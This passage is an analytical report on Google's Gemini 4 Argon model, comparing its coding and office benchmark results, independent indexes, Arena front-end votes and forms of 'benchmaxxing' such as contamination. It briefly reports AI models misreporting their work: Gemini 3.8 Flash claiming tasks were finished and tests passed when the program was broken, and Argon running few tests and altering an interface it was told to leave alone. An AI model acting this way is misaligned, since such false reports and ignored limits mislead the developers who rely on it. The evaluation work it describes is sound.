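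### Which tests and rivals Google chose

The October table looks best for Argon outside coding. Actu Alt Plus counted 14 first places in 19 tests, including all four tests of office work. On a legal test, Argon scored 19.6% and its best rival 6.7%. An automated audit, The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), counted 13 outright leads, one tie and five losses. The two counts agree if Actu Alt Plus treated the tie as a first place. The tie was almost certainly on CWE-bench, a test of repairing security flaws, where Argon and Astra both scored 68%. Argon came first or tied for first in about three-quarters of all tests but in only half of the coding tests, although Google had put real-world coding first in its description of the model.

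Google has not always compiled such tables in the same way. For *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026), Google DeepMind took some results from outside leaderboards and ran other tests itself. This is normal in the industry, because no company can easily run every rival's model at its best settings. As a result, neighbouring scores in a row may come from organisations that used different harnesses, time limits and numbers of attempts.

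The October table compared Argon with three rivals: Astra, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. It left out Meta's Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was one point behind Argon on Artificial Analysis's general index at the time of the announcement. By 12 October, the day before Google published the table, Meta had reported a DeepSWE score of 79.0% for the strongest version of Muse Wonder. Google may have finished its table before Meta's figure appeared, but anyone who read the DeepSWE row as a ranking of all models would have put Argon first, although Meta had already claimed a higher score. Argon's lead over Opus 5.5 is weak evidence that Argon programs better, and Meta's lead of 1.1 points, or about one task, is weaker still.

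Google's choice of tests affected how Argon compared more than its choice of rivals did. The later table on its website, which promotes the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, no longer includes DeepSWE or Vibe Code Bench, the two coding tests Argon had won. Companies often drop a test once most good models do well on it, so the change may be routine. Argon ranks last of the four models on FrontierSWE and third on Terminal-Bench, the two coding tests that remain from October.

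Actu Alt Plus tried to rank the models more fairly by averaging the four October scores. Opus 5.5 came first with 73.3%, followed by Astra with 71.9% and Argon with 70.6%. The average includes the benchmarks Argon lost, but it gives FrontierSWE's 34 tasks the same weight as DeepSWE's 113 and mixes partial-credit scores with pass-or-fail ones. It also depends heavily on Opus 5.5's Terminal-Bench score. With the later Terminal-Bench scores of 59.6% for Opus 5.5, 59.1% for Astra and 57.1% for Argon, and the other scores unchanged, Opus 5.5 would average about 71.6% and Argon 70.5%.

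## What independent tests found

Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, two companies that run their own tests of AI models, had access to Argon before the public did. On 30 September Artificial Analysis placed it level with GPT-6 Astra, and Vals placed it first of 41 models. Both rankings use composite indexes, which combine several benchmarks into a single number and cover much besides programming. Outside tests of coding alone were mostly less favourable, and in one published four weeks later, Argon scored far behind its rivals.

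### How the Artificial Analysis index is built

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark results. Artificial Analysis runs every benchmark itself and converts each result to a scale from 0 to 100 before weighting it. When Google announced Argon, the index was at version 4.3, which combined ten benchmarks in four groups.

| Group | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight | Private tasks or answers |
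|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with thousands of files | 15% | Yes |
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Work tasks from 44 occupations | 10% | No |
| Agents | AutomationBench-AA | Routine jobs across several business apps | 5% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs on the command line | 10% | No |
| Coding | SciCode | Short scientific programs | 10% | No |
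| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% | Yes |
| General | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 10% | No |
| General | AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | No |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level exam questions | 10% | No |
| Science | CritPt | Research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |

Coding made up 20% of the index, and half of that came from SciCode, a set of 288 small problems drawn from laboratory work in 16 sciences. Writing short programs for scientists has little in common with changing a large product that other people maintain. Artificial Analysis' page on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, marked SciCode as "under review", and the next version of the index dropped it. Terminal-Bench, with a tenth of the total weight, was the only other coding test and the only part of the index in which an agent did work resembling a software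 engineer's. Its tasks also cover machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media.

Both coding tests were public, so an AI company could have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private tests in its index to 40% to make it harder for AI companies to game the results. Version 4.3 raised that weight to 45%, but none of the private tests covered coding.

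### Argon's scores at launch

Argon scored 53, the same as Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 56. Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 30, and its small Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41. At the start of September, Artificial Analysis had ranked Google seventh among AI companies, behind the two leaders as well as Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese firms. Argon moved Google up to third.

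Argon was also cheaper to run than Astra at first, at $1.99 per index task against $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis. The company calculates this figure from the tokens a model reads and writes on each benchmark, priced at the developer's rates and weighted like the index. Argon's advantage came entirely from Google's half-price launch offer, since it wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra wrote 27,000. At the standard price, Argon costs $3.98 per task, about a fifth more than Astra. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a summary of Google's release post, gives 30 November as the offer's end date. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point below Argon on the index, cost little more than a third as much as Argon did during the offer.

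These figures give some support to the employees who worried that Argon would be expensive to run, but the figures measure what customers pay, not Google's own costs.

Argon's most distinctive result was its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of factual questions. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly; the rest are questions it declined. Argon's rate was 15%, the lowest of any model that scored 45 or more on the index, compared with 51% for Astra. Out of every 100 questions, Argon answered 50 correctly, got about 8 wrong and declined the other 42. Astra answered 63 correctly but got about 19 wrong.

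This could matter to a programmer asking what a software library can do. It does not test whether a coding agent reports honestly on its own work, such as which tests it ran.

### Why a tie on the index says little about coding

Suppose an index has four parts with equal weights, and coding is the first. One model scores 60, 50, 50 and 52. Another scores 48, 54, 55 and 55. Both average 53, but the first is 12 points better at coding, while the second averages 4 points better on the other three parts.

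In general, if a part of an index has weight *w*, a model that trails by *d* points on that part can still tie overall by leading on the rest by an average of

*wd* / (1 − *w*).

With coding at 20%, as in September, a lead of only 3 points elsewhere would offset a deficit of 12 points in coding.

Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 in Artificial Analysis' results, but Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench, with 59.1% to Fable's 52.0%. Fable did better on SciCode and on the office projects in AA-Briefcase.

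Coding also contributed little to the tie between Argon and Astra, so the tie is almost no help to a programmer choosing between them. Astra led by two points on Terminal-Bench, which was worth 0.2 points on the index. Argon gained 1.8 points over Astra from its lower hallucination rate but lost 1.3 from its weaker factual knowledge. It gained another half a point on AutomationBench-AA, where agents work through business apps such as Gmail and Salesforce, by scoring 78% to Astra's 69% or so.

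### Terminal-Bench 4.0

On Terminal-Bench alone, Argon scored 57%, compared with 64% for Sonnet 5.5, 60% for Opus 5.5 and 59% for Astra. Artificial Analysis ran each of the 66 tasks three times and averaged the results, so each model made 198 attempts. Argon's score corresponds to 113 successes, Astra's to 117 and Sonnet's to 127.

Even with three runs, 66 tasks are too few to separate models this close. Argon's gap to Sonnet is slightly smaller than the standard error of about 8 points, and its gaps to Astra and Opus are much smaller. The result is good evidence that Argon belongs in this group, but its last place could be due to chance.

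Argon clearly improves on Google's earlier work. It scored 53 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had solved hardly anything. This benchmark accounts for 5.3 points of Argon's 23-point lead over that model on the whole index. Insiders who told Bloomberg that Google had caught up could cite this test as well as the company's own DeepSWE figures. But a different benchmark is more useful for judging the sceptics' complaint, which was about how the model handled everyday work.

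### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

On 27 October, two weeks after Argon's general release, Artificial Analysis published version 5 of its index with a new coding test, FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the test from 132 tasks in real open-source repositories and keeps the tasks private. The score reflects whether a maintainer, who decides which changes go into a project, would merge the agent's work.

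A change can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to a maintainer. It may rewrite unrelated files, ignore the project's style or risk breaking something later. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that Cognition gave reasons like these when it introduced the first FrontierCode in June. According to Artificial Analysis, automatic tests and a language model with a written list of criteria grade the work, although 杨 says the maintainers grade it themselves. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero.

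Opus 5.5 led with 46%, and Astra and Sonnet 5.5 both scored 42%. Argon scored 25.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did slightly better with 28%, although it trailed Argon by 18 points on the overall index.

Argon's deficit of about 16 points to Astra is unlikely to be due to chance. With 132 tasks, the standard error of the difference is at most 5.7 points, so the gap is nearly three times as large. Argon's lead on DeepSWE was smaller than one standard error under the same assumptions. Of all the outside results on coding, the 16-point deficit gives the sceptics the most support. A model whose code usually works, but which a careful colleague would often send back, would do well on most benchmarks and still annoy its reviewers. Google Cloud's engineers found such faults in Argon's first attempt to speed up the Agent Development Kit, when it changed a public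 interface it had been told to leave alone.

Contamination, meaning that benchmark tasks or solutions were in the training data, could also explain part of Argon's weaker result here, because a model that owed its earlier scores to contamination would do worse on private tasks. It is unlikely to be the full explanation, since Argon came first on AutomationBench-AA, whose 657 tasks are also unpublished. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had similarly uneven coding results: it scored 67% on Terminal-Bench, the highest of any model, and 25.5% on FrontierCode. Finishing a job on the command line and writing a change that a maintainer would merge seem to be partly separate skills, and Argon is not the only model that is much better at the first.

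Artificial Analysis ran FrontierCode in Stirrup, its own harness, and Argon may do better in Google's Antigravity. But Astra and the Claude models were also tested outside their makers' products. The language model that grades the work could grade it differently than real maintainers would, and the test was not designed to measure the front-end work that one of Bloomberg's sources criticised.

Combining the two coding tests into one score shows how much the totals hid. Raschka (2026), an AI researcher who keeps an online gallery of model designs, calculates a coding score from version 5 that weights FrontierCode at 60% and Terminal-Bench at 40%, in line with their weights in the index. The last row of the table shows the three models' scores under his method.

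| | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index, version 4.3 | 58 | 53 | 53 |
| Whole index, version 5 | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 57.1% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 42% | 25.7% |
| Both coding tests combined | 51 | 49 | 38 |

Argon and Astra were tied on the index at launch, but by this measure they are 11 points apart in coding. Nearly all of the gap comes from FrontierCode.

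Argon's office work was uneven in a similar way. In AA-Briefcase, judges check each piece of work against a list of requirements and compare it with another model's work on the same task. At launch Argon met 65% of the requirements, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded. But on the benchmark's Elo scale, where a model gains points by winning comparisons, it scored 1576 for the quality of its analysis and only 1308 for presentation. The result shows that Argon could do what a task required and still deliver something that looked worse than its rivals' work. It doesn't confirm the complaint about front-end design, because the tasks involved reports and spreadsheets, not websites.

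### First place on the Vals Index

Argon got its best outside result from Vals AI, whose *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists it first on the Vals Index with 68.9%, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 67.0%, Opus 5.5 with just under 67.0%, Fable 5.1 with 65.8% and Astra with 63.1%. Argon was also cheaper than the three Claude models, at $15.68 per test against $32.14 for Opus. If Vals used the launch price, as seems likely, Argon would now cost about as much as Opus.

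Google promoted this first-place ranking in its October post. The Stochastic Parrot noted that Google's comparison chart did not include the runner-up, Sonnet 5.5. The ranking is still correct, and an outside company produced it.

Like the Artificial Analysis index, the Vals Index combines several kinds of work, including finance, coding, law and tax. Argon came first on Vals's financial analysis test with 65.4%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Part of Argon's overall lead may therefore come from a strength in finance that Google's models share.

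Vals also tested Argon on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Argon got a perfect score, tying with Astra for first place. Contest problems require a clever method and an exact answer, but nobody has to maintain the program afterwards. Argon's programming scores range from perfect on contest problems to about 26% when the code has to be good enough for a maintainer to accept.

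### Why outside rankings differ from Google's

Argon leads Astra by almost 6 points on the Vals Index. It tied with Astra on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index but trails by 7 points on version 5. The results differ mainly because the indexes use different tasks. Version 5 also changed several tests outside coding, and FrontierCode accounts for only about 2.4 of the 7 points. Google, which has a commercial interest in Argon, chose the 19 benchmarks in its own table.

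Scores also depend on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis tests all models the same way, while Google's table mixed results from different testers. The Stochastic Parrot found that Google had produced Argon's score in ten of the table's 19 rows. Outside testing can also favor Argon. On Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis reported a lower score for Opus 5.5 than Google's table did, which made Argon look better by comparison.

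The reasoning setting can have a larger effect than either. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum on version 5 of the index, and maximum effort costs ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference equals Argon's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on version 4.3. Outside testers usually report each model at its highest setting, and the ranking may change at lower settings because some models' scores drop more than others.

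Small technical decisions can also affect test results. Artificial Analysis tested Argon with a new Google feature that pauses a long response and resumes it in another request, so that the model can reason for up to a million tokens without the connection timing out. A tester who didn't use the feature might record a failure where Artificial Analysis recorded a success. Artificial Analysis also repeats a request up to 30 times if the service hosting the model breaks down, so that an outage doesn't count against the model.

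In its index, Artificial Analysis runs the two coding tests three times and CritPt five times, but AA-Briefcase only once. A score from a single run of 91 office tasks depends more on luck, and AA-Briefcase has the largest weight in version 4.3 of the index.

### Where Argon stands now

Version 5 raised coding to 25% of the index and private tests to 60%. Argon came sixth with 50, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its three-point drop from 53 doesn't mean the model got worse, because, as Raschka points out, scores from different versions can differ when the tests change. Only its position relative to other models tested on the same version is informative.

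Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% on the revised set of factual questions, while Astra's stayed at about 50%. New questions alone would not obviously lower one model's rate so much and leave the other's unchanged. Artificial Analysis may have retested Argon after the general release, in which case the public version could differ from the one it tested in September.

Argon was Google's best model on version 5 for one day. On 28 October Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place with 59, nine points above Argon and at almost the same cost per task. Google had also made progress in coding. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon, running in the command-line version of Antigravity, came second on the company's Coding Agent Index, which tests a model together with a harness. Carbon scored 59, behind Opus 5.5 in Claude Code with 62.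 On FrontierCode 1.1, an earlier version of the maintainers' test, Carbon had 51% and Opus 56%. Carbon's score can't be compared directly with Argon's 25.7% on version 2.0, but its five-point gap to Opus is much smaller than Argon's 20-point gap.

Carbon has since lost first place. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, it scored slightly higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis, but ranked only third. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had entered the index in second place shortly before. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neon also replaced Argon in the Gemini app, five weeks after Argon's general release. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* now lists Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, Carbon second with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%, about seven points above Argon.

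## What outside developers found once they could use the model

From 13 October, any paying developer could test the employees' complaints on their own code, but few have published detailed accounts under their own names. The best outside evidence comes from blind votes in which thousands of people compared web pages built by different models. These votes support the complaint about front-end design.

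### Few programmers published detailed tests

Outsiders had little time to write detailed reports on Argon, because Google's Carbon overtook it about two weeks after the general release. Access to Antigravity, Google's own harness, was also limited. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reported that only Ultra subscribers could use Argon there. APPSO's *Gemini 4发布！性价比“斩杀”GPT-6和Opus 5.5，重回御三家* (2026) also lists the Pro plan. Other programmers could use the Gemini app, or pay by the token and bring their own harness.

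For *Gemini 4 Argon Draws a Python Reading a Book*, Real Python, a tutorial site for the Python language, had Argon write a program that draws the picture in the title. The site then gave it tasks covering modern syntax, knowledge of recent Python releases, edits that should change only one thing, and functions that don't exist. The focused edits come closest to what a maintainer would check, but all of these tasks are tiny, and a model could do them all well and still struggle in a program with hundreds of files.

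A more revealing account concerns an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *Gemini 3.5 -3.8 flash review on real ML and DS jobs*, posted on Google's forum for AI developers, a programmer describes using it in Antigravity on a real project with many files. A second coding model reviewed the work in two rounds. After one new feature, the application no longer started because Flash had left a module incomplete and referred to something that didn't exist. The programmer could accept bugs, but was more concerned that the agent kept reporting that it had finished and its tests had passed when wider checks showed that the program was broken.

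This is one person's experience, and Argon may behave differently. But Flash had scored almost as well as Argon on DeepSWE, so a model can evidently score that well and still exasperate someone who relies on it for a real project. Argon had shown a milder form of the same fault when it ran only a small fraction of the available tests in Google Cloud's first attempt to speed up the Agent Development Kit.

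### How a blind vote on web pages works

Arena, a company formerly called LMArena that ranks AI models by public preference, runs the best-known vote on front-end work. In the original procedure, described in LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, a visitor asks for something such as a basic chess game or a copy of a news site, and two models each build a web app. The visitor tries both without knowing which model made which, then votes for the better one. The ranking now also covers longer jobs in which a model uses tools over several steps, according to Arena (2026).

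Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. It finds the set of scores that best fits all the wins and losses. On the usual Elo scale, familiar from chess, a competitor that leads another by *d* points should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 15 points only 52%.

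Design Arena, a separate site, runs similar votes on websites, games, mobile apps and other visual work. Rozier (2026) gives its results for 20 November in *Web design*. Simple win rates would be misleading, because some models face harder opponents than others. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked above Claude Fable 5.1 even though Sol had won exactly half of its contests and Fable had won 59.5%, presumably because Sol had faced stronger models.

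The number of votes limits how precise a score can be. In mid-November, Carbon had 2,120 votes on Arena's front-end ranking, and its score had a margin of error of 15 points either way, equivalent to about two percentage points in its chance of winning. So models within a few points of each other are effectively tied.

### Argon's place in the front-end ranking

凤凰网 reported that in the week of 9 to 15 November, Anthropic's models held the first three places for front-end work and Argon was not in the top ten. Google's Hydrogen was tenth with a score of 1704. Below that, the published table lists only Chinese models, so it doesn't give Argon's score. Argon almost certainly had enough votes to be ranked, since Google had released it weeks before Hydrogen, so its score was almost certainly no higher than 1704. That limit gives a minimum for how often its rivals should beat it.

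| Model | Front-end score | Expected share of wins against Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1838 | at least 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1815 | at least 65% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1768 | at least 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1764 | at least 59% |

These gaps are several times larger than the scores' margins of error, so they are very unlikely to be due to luck. Argon may still produce good pages. Even against Opus 5.5, voters might prefer Argon's page about a third of the time.

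Argon did much better in Arena's general text vote, which uses the same method. It came second that week with a score of 1522, just behind Carbon and 15 points ahead of Opus 5.5. Voters thus slightly preferred Argon's written answers to Opus's, but clearly preferred the web pages Opus made. A general dislike of Google's models could not explain this difference, and the vote is blind. The result fits the employee's complaint that Argon was weak at front-end design in particular, and is also compatible with Argon's high score on Vibe Code Bench.

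Part of the gap may come from reasoning settings. Arena ranks some models more than once, at different reasoning levels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1772 at extra-high and 1715 at high, which is Argon's top level. The comparison is still fair for a developer who wants the best available result, but one who normally runs Claude at a lower setting would notice a smaller difference.

Coding models were also improving quickly. On 19 June, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's front-end ranking with a score of 1654. That score would have ranked around 20th in mid-November, if Arena's scale stayed roughly constant. An employee who called Argon weak in September was probably comparing it with models that had improved a great deal over the summer.

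### What the votes leave out

Arena voters judge a finished page, usually a small one that the model built from scratch. Google's engineers more often have to change an existing product and match its buttons, colours and layout. A striking animation may win votes but be useless in an office tool. Voters don't have to read the code, change it a month later or check that a blind person can use the page.

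A vote also doesn't show why one page lost. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that visitors still see applications that contain errors. Argon could have lost some contests because its pages looked clumsy and others because a button didn't work. Either fault could have prompted the complaint about front-end design from Bloomberg's source.

Arena has a commercial interest in the companies that use its rankings. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by June. Design Arena is a useful second source, although it covers more than web pages. On 20 November, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba held the first seven places in its combined ranking of agents, with Opus 5.5 first. Google's models were therefore behind on visual work there too, including Carbon and the newly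 released Neon if the site had ranked them by then.

Argon also did poorly on Android Bench, Google's own automatically scored test of Android programming. In an update of 26 October, it passed 21.3% of tasks, against 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to IT之家's *谷歌更新Android Bench* (2026). IT之家 ranked it fifth, and HelenTech's *最新 Android Bench、Gemini 4 Argon は 6 位* (2026) ranked it sixth. Google had good reason to want its own model to score well, so favouritism towards rivals is unlikely to explain the result.

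### Google's figures on how its programmers used Argon

The usage figures reported at the general release cover Google's own staff. APPSO reported that more than 100,000 people inside the company had tried Argon by then. If the "thousands of Googlers" who had praised the model numbered 9,000, they would be fewer than one in ten of those users. Most people who like a tool never write in to say so, and many who dislike it don't either. Hundreds of employees could have had trouble with Argon and still have been a very small minority of its users.

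Google also said that teams using Argon in Antigravity had submitted over 35% more code written by agents, while rollbacks fell by nearly a third. A rollback removes a change after it has entered the shared code, usually because it broke something. It is unclear whether the number of rollbacks fell or their rate, because Reuters' wording suggests the number and APPSO describes a rate. If the number fell by a third while submissions rose by 35%, the share of changes rolled back fell by roughly half. If the rate fell by a third, the number of rollbacks fell by about 10%.

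Either would be a real improvement, but the rollback figure is more useful. Engineers can submit more agent-written code simply because they write less by hand, but they don't undo working changes without a reason. The figure only partly answers the sceptics, though. The teams had presumably used older Gemini models, so it doesn't show how Argon compares with Claude or Astra. Early adopters may also have been the teams whose work suited Argon best. Engineers also rarely roll back working code because it produces an ugly page or is hard to read.

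The largest job in the release was on Chrome, Google's browser. APPSO reported that the Chrome team, with Argon's help, reworked 6 million lines of old code in a few weeks, out of 40 million in total, and eliminated an entire class of crashes. Reviewing that much code at 400 lines an hour would take 15,000 hours, or about a month of full-time work for a hundred people, so Google probably relied on automatic checks for most of it. Like the work on the video decoder, the job had little to do with how a page looks.

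### Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

Google followed Argon with three more models in quick succession. Sources disagree about when it released the first, Carbon. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, dates it to 29 October, and Constantin to 10 November. Google had probably given a limited group access first, as it had with Argon. Hydrogen came out on 12 November and Neon on 18 November, according to Constantin.

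In an early December post, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google presents Carbon as its strongest model for advanced reasoning and long agent jobs. It says Hydrogen is built for "rapid execution and everyday coding" and places Neon between the two. Some employees had said Argon did poorly at everyday coding, but Google doesn't mention Argon in the post, so it doesn't claim that the new models program better.

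Arena's voters preferred Carbon's and Neon's web pages to Argon's. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Carbon was fourth in the front-end ranking with 1769 points and Neon was sixth with 1765, 凤凰网 reported, while Argon was again outside the top ten. Both new models were level with OpenAI's best. Opus 5.5 remained 50 points ahead of Carbon, enough to win about 57% of their contests. Hydrogen's result a week earlier is more surprising. Google sold it as a fast model for routine work at a lower price than Argon, yet it finished above its predecessor. Argon's weakness at web pages therefore probably had more to do with how Google trained it than with its size or computing power.

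The new models also overtook Argon at agent work more broadly. Arena ranks agents separately, using measures such as whether users confirm that a task succeeded and how often they praise or criticise the result. At its general release, Argon was fifth, just behind Astra. By late November it had dropped to eleventh, according to 杨, with Neon second and Carbon fourth. Some Google employees had worried in September that rivals would improve faster than Gemini. Argon did fall behind quickly, but partly because Google's own models overtook it.

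Testers who measured coding more directly mostly compared the new models with Anthropic's instead of with Argon. Constantin reported that Artificial Analysis gave Neon 59 as a coding agent, against 58 for both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The one-point lead is too small to matter, but Neon cost $6.86 per task, a little over half as much as Opus, which would make a difference to anyone who runs agents all day. Carbon had also scored 59 in October, when Opus had 62. Opus's later drop to 58 suggests that Artificial Analysis had changed its tasks or settings, so the two scores of 59 may not be equivalent. Neon also beat Opus by about seven points on CursorBench 4.1, which draws on 4,200 real programming sessions, according to 杨.

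Peter Gostev, a researcher at Arena, published a comparison on 20 November. He asked Neon and several Claude models for a 3D panorama of the Hagia Sophia, a model of the White House and a game about running across rooftops. 杨 reports that Neon did better on speed, cost and how usable the results were, while its competitors made mistakes such as putting things at the wrong coordinates. Unlike most reports on Argon, this test has a named author and named tasks. Gostev did not test Argon on the tasks that 杨 describes, so the comparison can't show how much Google had improved.

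Google's December post also shows 14 projects by outside users, including a seaplane simulator, a koi pond and a stained-glass stacking game. Nearly all are visual, and one turns an ordinary volume slider into a small animated world. They show that people can make attractive things with the new models, but Google picked them, and the post includes no failed attempts. Only one compares two models on the same request. A user asked both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Hydrogen for an animated desert ranch, which Hydrogen built in under a minute. When Google launched Argon, its own engineers, Weale and colleagues, had warned that demonstrations built from an empty folder "tell a working software engineer very little" about how a model handles existing code.

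## How a model can score well on coding tests and still disappoint

Two of Bloomberg's sources thought Gemini 4 Argon suffered from benchmaxxing, the pursuit of benchmark scores at the expense of usefulness. Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, discussed the general problem with Bloomberg. According to 鲍, he compared a company that boasts about benchmarks to a parent who boasts about a child's score on the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Chen said such scores don't carry over to the real world, and he called the problem extremely harmful.

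Chen has a commercial interest in saying so, because Surge AI sells training data and human evaluation to AI companies, and a company that distrusts automatic benchmarks has more reason to buy both. His comparison is also less damning than he seems to have intended, because SAT scores do predict university grades, though far from perfectly. They would predict them less well for a student who had practised only SAT questions for a year, and hardly at all for one who had seen the test beforehand. Whether a model's high benchmark score is misleading likewise depends on how the model achieved it.

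According to 鲍, customers judge models mainly by benchmark results, which pushes AI companies to work on those results. A buyer can compare two percentages in seconds, while a proper trial on the buyer's own code may take engineers weeks. This pressure can distort a model even if nobody is dishonest. A team with a target on one benchmark will first fix the faults that lower its score, and can leave others, such as a clumsy page layout, until after the launch.

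The word "benchmaxxing" therefore covers everything from ordinary priorities to cheating. The public evidence about Argon varies a good deal by practice.

### Benchmark answers in the training data

Contamination, in which a model sees a test's answers during training, can be accidental because many benchmarks take their tasks from the same public code that companies use for training. The best evidence for it comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects, which OpenAI released in August 2024. AI companies quoted their scores on it at nearly every launch, but OpenAI stopped in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's reasons.

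One reason was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. In 82 of the tasks, the engineers found flaws in the tests or the description that made the task extremely hard or impossible. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The hidden tests called a function named "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

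Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge should score at most about 84%. By the time of the audit, the best score was already 80.9%.

A model that remembers the official solution can get past that limit, because it knows which names the tests expect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one required a new setting called "edit_only" in Django, a toolkit for building websites, but the task description didn't ask for it. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that Django had perhaps added such a setting around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best score over the previous six months. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, since GPT-5.2 may have guessed a few of the answers and memory can also help with tasks that have no flaws. Still, the comparison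 gives an idea of how much of a small lead could come from memory.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to check GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. GPT-5 received each task with its solution and tests, and had 15 turns to get the model being tested to reproduce those details. Another model graded how much was reproduced, and a further check on the worst cases confirmed that GPT-5 had not given away the answer in its questions. All three models reproduced the solution or the exact description of some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix that stops usernames from ending in a line break, including the line numbers of the change.

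This proves that the models had seen those tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points each gained as a result. A model can also use material it has seen even when questioning doesn't reveal it. Gemini 3 Flash is older and smaller than Argon, and no one has published a similar interrogation of Argon. Still, the result shows that at least one Gemini model trained on benchmark material, so Google's filters didn't keep all of it out.

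Contamination probably doesn't explain Argon's record on DeepSWE, because Datacurve commissioned new tasks and kept the solutions out of the open-source projects. Contamination would require the tasks themselves to have leaked into Google's training data, and no public evidence suggests that they did. Terminal-Bench's tasks are public, so they could more easily have entered the training data, but Argon trailed its rivals on that benchmark.

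A new benchmark may also become contaminated over time. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and tested it for contamination in the same way. It already found some cases, though they were fewer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete solution.

### Practice on tasks that resemble the test

A company can train a model for a benchmark even if it keeps every benchmark task out of the training data. Coding models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes thousands of tasks that a computer can mark, and the easiest ones to produce closely resemble benchmark tasks.

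A model learns much about programming from such tasks, but it also learns some habits that mainly help on tests. The task description always contains enough information to proceed, and the work ends when the tests pass. The model can't ask a colleague what the description meant, and usually nobody will have to read or maintain the code. A model that has adapted to these conditions will do well on similar benchmarks, but in everyday programming it may guess when it should ask a question, or stop as soon as the program runs.

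Testers can test for this by giving the model work that needs the same skills in an unfamiliar form. If its results drop much more than its rivals' do, its training was probably narrow. Searching the training data for copied solutions won't help, since there are none.

Google's scores show this kind of pattern. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the company's small model, came within half a point of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE. On the general index that Artificial Analysis used in September, it was 17 points behind Opus and 12 behind Astra. Heavy training on tasks like DeepSWE's would produce this result, but it may have an innocent cause. DeepSWE may have become too easy to separate good models, which would explain why so many of them score between 73% and 79%. Or Google may have put most of its effort into programming, which it had good reason to do after the trouble with Gemini 3.5 Pro.

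Argon scored 52 points lower on FrontierCode, a private test, than on DeepSWE, while Astra scored 32 points lower. FrontierCode also applies a stricter standard, so Argon's larger drop could come from untidy work as easily as from unfamiliar tasks.

Of the practices people call benchmaxxing, this one fits Argon's results best and is the hardest to prove from outside Google. Settling the question would require seeing the tasks Google trained the model on, which are not public.

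### Picking the version with the best score

Training produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, and benchmark scores are a convenient way for a company to choose which one to release. But luck affects every score, since most coding benchmarks have few tasks, and the highest score probably owes more to luck than the others do.

Suppose a team tests *n* checkpoints that are all equally good, and that chance alone spreads their scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of *σ* points. The best score will exceed the true ability by, on average,

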